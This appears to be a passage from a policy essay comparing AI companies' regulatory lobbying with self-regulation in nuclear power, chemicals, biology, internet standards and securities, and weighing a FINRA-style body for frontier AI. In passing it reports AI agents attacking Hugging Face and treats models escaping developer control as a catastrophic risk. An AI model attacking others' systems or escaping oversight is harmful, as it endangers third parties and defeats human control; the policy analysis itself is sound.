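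OpenAI's agenda of June 2026 is more detailed but less ambitious. OpenAI wants Congress to require CAISI, the government's testing centre, to evaluate the most capable models, but does not propose that CAISI or anyone else be able to stop a release if the results are bad. It includes international bodies only among several "more ambitious ideas" for the future, and these would help countries coordinate on risks, safeguards and incidents. OpenAI no longer asks for an authority that could inspect a laboratory or restrict its models.

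OpenAI's 2023 document described what the world might eventually need, while the newer agenda lists what the company wants from governments now. But its models have become far more capable since then, so if OpenAI still held its earlier view, one would expect it to ask for more of that agency by now.

At the time of the Paris summit in February 2025, Anthropic argued that governments should enforce transparency about companies' safety plans. By June 2026 it considered transparency insufficient. Its framework would let the government block or deter the release of a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe, with fines tied to worldwide revenue that rise for repeated violations. Anthropic also proposes a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, to stop companies from choosing lenient ones. This would answer much of Karpf's objection if someone outside the industry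 ran the system.

### What have they lobbied for?

A company's response to a specific bill shows more clearly than an essay which regulatory powers it would accept. OpenAI's response to the EU's AI Act diverged from its own proposals. In May 2023, the same week OpenAI suggested an international agency, Altman said the company might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He withdrew the remark two days later. The following month, *Time* published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk in themselves.

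In August 2025, a year after opposing SB 1047, OpenAI responded to SB 53, the bill that became California's transparency law. It urged Governor Newsom to treat companies as complying with state rules if they had already signed the EU's code of practice or a federal testing agreement. OpenAI now supports SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois, but these are mostly disclosure laws, and it wants a federal law to replace them.

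Anthropic's record is also mixed. In July 2024 it asked California to weaken SB 1047, partly by dropping a proposed state agency and relying more on penalties after harm had occurred. Legislators made several of the changes, and Amodei then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. Anthropic later backed the three state transparency laws before OpenAI did.

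In October 2026, *Politico* obtained a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted and was showing to lawmakers. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would need a federal judge's order to block a model, and no other part of the federal government could suspend a model's development, release or internal use.

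The word "imminent" could matter more than the numbers. Suppose a model could teach a novice to make a virus over six months. The eventual death toll might be enormous, but the developer could argue that the harm was not imminent until someone had started making the virus. If it had released the weights by then, a court order would come too late.

The requirement for a judge is easier to defend, given how the administration had treated Anthropic that year. But the draft would also have overridden some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports. In June, Anthropic had said that only a federal law at least as strong as its framework should do that. The framework's threshold was a "significant" risk of catastrophe, which is lower than the draft's threshold of an imminent one, so the draft doesn't seem to have met Anthropic's condition.

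Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, concluded that Anthropic's leaked draft bill would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. He and others also considered the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte had introduced in the House. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, agreed that it was weaker but called it "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier laboratories had done. Four days after the leak, Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

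Federal proposals now commonly override state law. A bipartisan House draft in June combined new duties on catastrophic risks with a three-year ban on state laws aimed at the development of AI models, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Companies reasonably object to following 50 different sets of rules. But if Congress replaces those rules with a weak law, the country may have fewer limits than before.

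Amodei's November principles reverse the most criticised parts of the draft. Under them, regulators could block training and internal use as well as release, states could add stronger protections, and a company that obeyed the law could still be sued for negligence. Amodei also promised to make passing such legislation one of his top priorities. Bullock called it "a very good essay" but predicted that Anthropic would keep opposing strong bills in practice, because the only federal bill it had promoted did none of what the essay describes. He thinks the company's whole lobbying record fits a wish to race ahead with as little oversight as possible. That goes too far, because Anthropic supported the state transparency laws, although none of those laws would have stopped it from training or releasing a model. To test the company's position, Bullock suggested that somebody write the strong federal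 bill Amodei describes and that Anthropic then say publicly whether it supports it.

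## What happened when other industries governed themselves?

AI companies have made joint safety promises for only about three years, but other industries and professions have much longer records of governing themselves. The table compares four American or American-led cases.

| | Who set the rules | Who checked | What a breach cost | What public power stood behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear operators, from 1979 | The operators and the institute they created | The institute, with staff on loan from other operators | Pressure from other chief executives, dearer insurance | A regulator that can shut a plant |
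| Chemical companies, from 1989 | Their trade association | Each company; outside auditors from 2005 | Expulsion, in theory | Environmental law and the threat of more |
| Biologists, 1974 to 1976 | Leading researchers | Colleagues | Reputation; later, research grants | The government agency that paid for much of the work |
| Internet engineers, from 1986 | Anyone who joins the discussion | Engineers who test whether products work together | Products that fail to connect | Very little, apart from early government funding |

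### The nuclear operators' private inspectors

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The companies that ran America's other reactors expected the public to blame all of them, and within months they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). A presidential commission concluded that meeting government rules was not enough and urged the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence", according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress. The NRC is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses and inspects American reactors.

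INPO has no legal authority, but it sends a team to each plant (about every 17 months when GAO studied it) to judge it against standards stricter than the law's. Gallier (2026), in *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*, counts 300 staff and about 60 people on loan from the industry, so a plant's inspectors can include people who run similar plants elsewhere. Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists numerical grades, industry pressure and the involvement of chief executives among the reasons it works. A chief executive whose plant gets a poor grade has to answer to other chief executives, who fear that his plant could ruin their companies too.

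Some members resisted INPO during its first five years, until a review by senior executives gave it more authority, according to a presentation published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. INPO can now take a complaint to a company's board, and its pressure has led to leadership changes. It also sends its reports to an insurer that the utilities sponsor, and a bad rating can affect a company's premium.

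These pressures were not always enough. INPO privately criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's board that its senior managers were to blame, and the president and chief executive soon left. INPO's detailed knowledge helped to change the management, but only after the NRC had shut the plant, which INPO had no power to do.

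*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a surprising success for self-regulation. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) offers some evidence for this, citing 1998 research which found that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so operators often save money by following INPO's advice.

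It is harder to say how much of the improvement in safety came from INPO, because the NRC also tightened its rules after 1979. INPO's evaluations and the NRC's inspections both missed serious damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers there discovered that acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the cooling water.

The NRC has also sometimes relied on INPO. In 1982 it cut back one kind of special inspection from ten plants a year to between three and six because INPO was doing similar work. In 1991 GAO found no evidence that INPO's evaluations were replacing the NRC's ordinary inspections. But in about 12 cases over two years, the NRC had decided not to issue a public warning because INPO had already warned the operators privately, so people living near the plants might not have known about the fault. When wider disclosure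 was suggested, INPO's officials replied that publishing their reports would make utilities defensive and less candid.

The issue has returned in 2026. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does", and has cited the industry's strong safety culture to defend a plan to reduce government inspections. Officials can use the success of a private inspectorate to argue for weakening the regulator that made companies take private inspection seriously.

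INPO also has trouble recruiting newcomers. Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs, but only one of nine start-ups in a government programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers by April. In July TerraPower became the first advanced reactor company to join INPO itself (Nuclear News, *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*, 2026). The utilities joined after an accident frightened them. Some founders of the new companies see membership as red tape, although an accident at one of their reactors would hurt the established utilities too.

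### Why did Responsible Care disappoint?

The chemical industry had much the same motive for governing itself. In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In 1989 the industry's American trade association, which had about 180 members, started a programme called Responsible Care and made participation a condition of membership.

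*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that members adopted ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 practices. The codes specified what activities companies had to carry out but not what results they had to achieve. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes" without setting an amount, so a company could in principle comply by using less office paper. Each company graded its own progress, and its chief executive signed the form. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so.

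King and Lenox used the programme to test two theories. Some scholars thought that embarrassment, shared values and the exchange of good methods would improve companies' behaviour even without penalties. Others expected dirty companies to join in order to look clean, and members to do less than they had promised. King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies using figures for 1987 to 1996 from the federal Toxic Release Inventory, a public record in which plants report the chemicals they emit.

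Pollution fell across the industry, but more slowly among the programme's members. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported Lenox's findings. By then, the programme had replaced its codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme that outsiders would verify.

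This kind of comparison can mislead if companies with stubborn pollution problems are the most likely to join. Economists later tried to correct for that in data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They predicted participation from facts that should not affect a plant's emissions, such as whether its owner had belonged to the trade association before the programme existed. They estimated that participation raised a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by 15.9% relative to similar plants outside the programme. The method depends on early membership having no other link to later pollution, which nobody can fully verify, but the result is in the same direction as the earlier one.

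To remedy this, the programme required members to be certified by outside auditors from 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found no statistically significant average effect on accidents. The trade association, the American Chemistry Council, gives a more favourable account in *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025), which reports that nearly 1,200 of its members' plants undergo outside audits and that members' hazardous air pollutants have fallen by 6% since 2017. Those figures do not show whether non-members did better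 or worse.

AI companies' safety frameworks resemble the chemical industry's original Responsible Care program, because each company assesses its own compliance. The White House Accord adds an outside auditor, but the chemical industry's experience suggests that this may not be enough, because an auditor can confirm that a company has a system for managing danger even if the system doesn't reduce the danger.

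### The biologists' pause

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join genes from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some of them worried that they might accidentally create a bacterium that spread disease. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off experiments that gave bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that put genes from animal viruses into bacteria. They could not enforce the request, but no laboratory is known to have broken the pause.

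In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide what should follow. They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the risk. Harmless experiments could be done on an ordinary lab bench, while riskier ones needed sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside. They continued to defer the most dangerous experiments. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of America's biomedical research, turned these precautions into detailed guidelines and made them a condition of its grants. It relaxed them over the following years as the dangers came to seem smaller than feared.

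Asilomar is the closest precedent for pacing, because researchers stopped work that they were able and eager to do, and restarted it under agreed conditions. But the pause had lasted only seven months when the meeting took place. Few laboratories had mastered the technique, and almost nobody was selling anything made with it. Genentech, the first company to build a business on it, was founded in 1976. A biologist who waited risked losing a discovery to a rival, but did not have investors expecting a return on billions of dollars of equipment.

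The NIH could also punish researchers who broke its guidelines by taking away their grants, but this would not work on a frontier laboratory like OpenAI, which does not need them. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, put altered genes into two patients in Israel and Italy without his university's approval. Although he did the work abroad, the NIH could punish him because he depended on American grants, and it took some of them away.

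The scientists at Asilomar mostly left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda, and residents near the laboratories had no vote. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology until a citizen panel had reviewed them. The panel let the work continue with some extra precautions. The scientists' agreement had not settled the matter for residents, but it gave the panel a starting point.

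### Why do internet standards need so little enforcement?

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the rules computers use to exchange data. It has no formal membership. Anyone can join its email discussions or attend its three meetings a year (Mueller and Yoo, 2025, *Taking Standards Seriously*). Its participants work by "rough consensus and running code", which means they do not need unanimity and they judge a proposal by whether somebody has made it work.

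In the late 1980s and early 1990s, standards made this way competed with a rival set that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had designed in advance, with the support of many governments. The ISO's design was thorough but too complicated, and it included features that few users wanted. The IETF's simpler standards already worked, and they prevailed. The American government also played a part. Its military had paid for much of the early network and in 1983 required computers on it to adopt the system that the internet still uses.

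A company that ignores an IETF standard mostly harms itself, because its software can't exchange data with anyone else's. The benefit of doing what others do takes the place of a penalty, as with the common format for accident reports discussed earlier.

The engineers have had less success with measures that benefit people other than those who adopt them. In 2000 the IETF recommended that network operators block outgoing traffic with a forged return address, which attackers use to overwhelm other people's websites. The operator pays for the filter, but the filter protects people on other networks. More than 20 years later, many networks still let forged traffic out. An agreement to withhold a dangerous AI model is much more like this filter than like a data format, so the IETF's success with formats is weak evidence that laboratories would keep such an agreement.

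### Which conditions does frontier AI meet?

INPO is the most encouraging precedent for laboratories restraining one another, because its members accept intrusive inspections and costly repairs. Whether AI laboratories could do the same depends on which of the conditions that made INPO work also hold for AI.

Nuclear utilities suffer for each other's mistakes, and NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* attributes their support for INPO to their recognition of this. Federal law has reinforced this shared risk since 1975. If an accident at any American reactor costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, every other reactor operator has to contribute to the bill. AI laboratories share some political risk but not the legal risk. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the White House sought promises from six companies, but California sued only OpenAI. A laboratory can even gain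 from a rival's accident by advertising itself as the safer choice. American utilities in 1979 could hardly take each other's customers, because most had regional monopolies.

A bad public reputation is more likely to make an industry start a programme of self-regulation than to make the programme work. Nash found that American trade associations imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public considered untrustworthy or unsafe. Chemical companies had a strong motive of this kind, yet those that joined their industry's programme did worse than those that didn't.

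Few companies develop frontier AI. INPO had 27 members, according to the NRC report, and Thomas, in his Lawfare article, expects an equivalent body for AI to have perhaps a dozen. But a small group helps only if it includes everyone who can cause the harm. An AI developer outside the group can release the weights of a dangerous model for anyone to run, whereas no chemical company could give away copies of its factory.

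Peer inspection would be much harder for AI laboratories than for nuclear utilities. An engineer visiting from another utility could learn how a plant trained its operators without taking any of its customers, but a Google researcher who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would see methods worth billions of dollars to Google. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's finished models, but for work inside the company they have turned to outsiders such as METR. These evaluators can protect secrets better than a rival would, though they have less experience of running a frontier laboratory and cannot call a chief executive before a meeting of other chief executives. The Frontier Model Forum's board consists mostly of policy and public-affairs staff, whereas INPO involves the chief executives directly.

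The NRC also backs INPO. A utility that defies INPO can lose its licence to run the plant, and its insurer reads INPO's reports. Laboratories in the United States need no licence to train or release a model, so an industry inspector's warning has no comparable force there. The EU can restrict or withdraw a model, which gives companies that sell in Europe some reason to heed such a warning. Insurers can't yet put similar pressure on laboratories. Thomas points out that cybersecurity insurers needed decades to make their customers safer, and succeeded by insisting on simple, well-known precautions such as prompt software updates. There is no comparable list of precautions for preventing an AI system from escaping its developer's control.

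Laboratories gain from following some safety standards. Protecting model weights from theft also protects the company's investment, and customers don't want an agent that deletes their files. But a rule that delays a profitable model reduces the company's income, so INPO's experience, in which safer plants also earned more money, does not apply to it.

Of these conditions, frontier AI has the small membership, part of the shared reputation and some of the useful standards. It has no strong regulator, and its companies compete with each other. Strong regulation and the lack of competition probably mattered most when a utility had to do something expensive. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* gives a similar list from King's later work. King thinks effective programmes use pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline members, and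 need clear and impartial evaluation.

The oil industry has already tried to copy INPO. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster in the Gulf of Mexico, a presidential commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling, and the commission's co-chairman said it would supplement strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010). In 2011 the companies set up a safety centre inside the American Petroleum Institute, which also lobbies for them. INPO deals only with safety and reliability, so its staff never have to weigh honest criticism of a member against the need to lobby Congress.

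### How would a FINRA for AI make and enforce a rule?

Thomas wants a law to supply the missing public power. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). This kind of arrangement dates from 1934. Brokerage firms must join FINRA. More than 3,000 belong, and their fees fund its $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's.

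A rule passes through five stages:

1. **Drafting.** FINRA writes the rule. The SEC currently requires a majority of its directors to be independent of the industry.
2. **Approval.** The public comments on a major change and the SEC decides whether to approve it, which often takes a few months. A minor change takes effect at once, but the SEC has 60 days in which to reverse it.
3. **Inspection.** FINRA examines its members and investigates suspected violations.
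4. **Penalty.** It can fine a firm, make it repay customers, suspend it or bar it from the business for good.
5. **Appeal.** The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

To apply this to AI, Congress would create a supervising agency and require every company above certain levels of computing power, revenue or research spending to join an industry body. Thomas would give that role to the Frontier Model Forum. Each member would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors whom the agency approved. The agency would make the final decisions on rules and penalties, partly because the American constitution limits how much public power Congress can give to a private group.

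Suppose the body adopted a rule on biological risk. A laboratory whose model scored above a set level on an agreed test would have to run further tests before deploying it. If the results were bad, the laboratory would have to add safeguards or withhold the model. If it deployed the model anyway, the body could suspend the model and fine the laboratory with the force of federal law. If the body did nothing, the agency could go to court itself. When researchers found a better test, the body could adopt it immediately, without waiting for Congress.

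Voluntary promises fail when a competitor can gain by refusing to join, and this design would remove that advantage for American companies. It would also give companies legal protection when they agree on safety rules, as brokers already have when they agree on their own rules. Because members would pay for the staff, the body could offer salaries that a government agency can't.

It has two weaknesses that FINRA does not. First, FINRA can stop a broker from trading, but no one can withdraw model weights that people have already downloaded, so the body would have to decide on open models before their release. Second, Thomas's example starts at deployment, but most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a model that OpenAI used only internally. The body would therefore also need rules for training and internal use, and inspectors inside the company to enforce them.

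FINRA's own history gives some reason for caution. In 1994 two economists noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide and the dealers' profits high. The dealers' own association, FINRA's predecessor, was supposed to police them. The SEC responded by requiring more diverse boards, with seats for the public. Bernie Madoff's fraud also escaped notice for years, although he ran a member firm. Thomas thinks that a dozen laboratories would be easier to watch than thousands of brokers, which is probably right for hidden fraud. But a dozen companies can collude more easily than thousands can, and each laboratory would have far more political influence than a typical broker.

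### What could it do about a developer abroad?

Thomas does not discuss foreign developers. FINRA can do nothing to a foreign broker that has no American business. A foreign broker that wants American customers must generally register and join FINRA, or work through an American firm that has done so.

An AI body could rely on the same pressure. Congress could, for example, require a laboratory in China to join before selling access to its model in the United States, and could forbid American cloud companies to host the model until it had passed the agreed tests. That might persuade a laboratory that wanted American revenue to join, provided its own government let it submit to the inspections.

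Now suppose the laboratory gives its weights away and has no office, staff or customers in America. The body could ask American websites to remove the files, but it could not stop people from downloading them elsewhere or control what someone in a third country did with the model. A fraud by an unregistered foreign broker mainly hurts the people who deal with the broker, but a disease designed with an unregistered model could spread to people who have never used AI.

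More than 120 securities regulators have signed an agreement to share information and help with each other's investigations across borders. Similar bodies for AI in several countries could recognise each other's tests and report violations, but each would rely on its own government to punish anyone. The only ways to influence a country that refused to take part would still be diplomacy, control over chips or an international agency that its members had chosen to obey.

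### Are private standards the best available choice?

Mueller and Yoo would rely much less on compulsion. They argue that open bodies like the IETF should write AI standards and that companies should decide whether to adopt them. They do not claim this would be ideal. A perfect system would be democratic, expert, quick and cheap to enforce, but those qualities conflict, since public consultation takes time and the people who know most about the technology often have a financial interest in it. They think their proposal should be compared with regulation as it really works, including its delays and mistakes.

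Mueller and Yoo see four advantages in private standards. Companies can try several approaches and keep the best, as when Wi-Fi beat Bluetooth for connecting computers to a network. People who build the systems can contribute what they know. A standards body can revise its work without passing a law, and companies in different countries can adopt the same text. Mueller and Yoo cite the Clipper Chip, a 1990s American scheme to give the police access to encrypted messages, as a warning about governments. Few people adopted it, and a researcher found serious flaws in the design.

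Mueller and Yoo acknowledge the drawbacks. A company may ignore a standard that reduces bias or danger, because following it may cost money without bringing any in. Large companies can pay specialists to attend every meeting, while a charity struggles to send anyone. If civil-society groups make up 15% of a body and most of them vote against a proposal, the other 85% may still declare a consensus. Mueller and Yoo suggest requiring consensus within each type of participant, so that companies could not outvote everyone else.

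They rely mainly on fear of something worse to make companies adopt standards that cost money. Courts may treat a widely accepted standard as evidence of reasonable care, the public may turn on a company that picks the weakest rules available, and the government can threaten to regulate if voluntary efforts fail. They cite research that found such threats change companies' behaviour. But companies have to believe the threat, and an American company that hears its president oppose guardrails and sees Congress consider overriding state laws has less reason to fear regulation than the argument requires.

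The IETF's method also depends on being able to fail safely, since engineers can release a protocol, watch it break and repair it. Mueller and Yoo acknowledge that waiting for proven methods could expose the public to avoidable harm, but reply that an untested standard may give only an illusion of safety. That is a good reason to experiment with ways of documenting a model or reporting its faults, but it does not justify waiting for trial and error to show which safeguards stop a model from helping to start a pandemic.

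Their case is therefore strongest for the everyday standards that most AI companies need, and they write mostly about those, in areas such as medical diagnosis, hiring and self-driving cars. Thomas's proposal covers only catastrophic risks from a handful of companies, so the two overlap less than their titles suggest. The EU already combines the approaches to some extent. Its AI Act makes safety duties compulsory and leaves the technical details to private standards bodies, where industry has most of the seats.

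Even standards bodies are not always open. Mueller and Yoo criticise ISO, whose AI work is among the most prominent, because independent experts and charities can usually take part only through national bodies that set their own entry rules. ISO's main standard for managing AI costs 199 Swiss francs to read, while the IETF publishes its standards for free.
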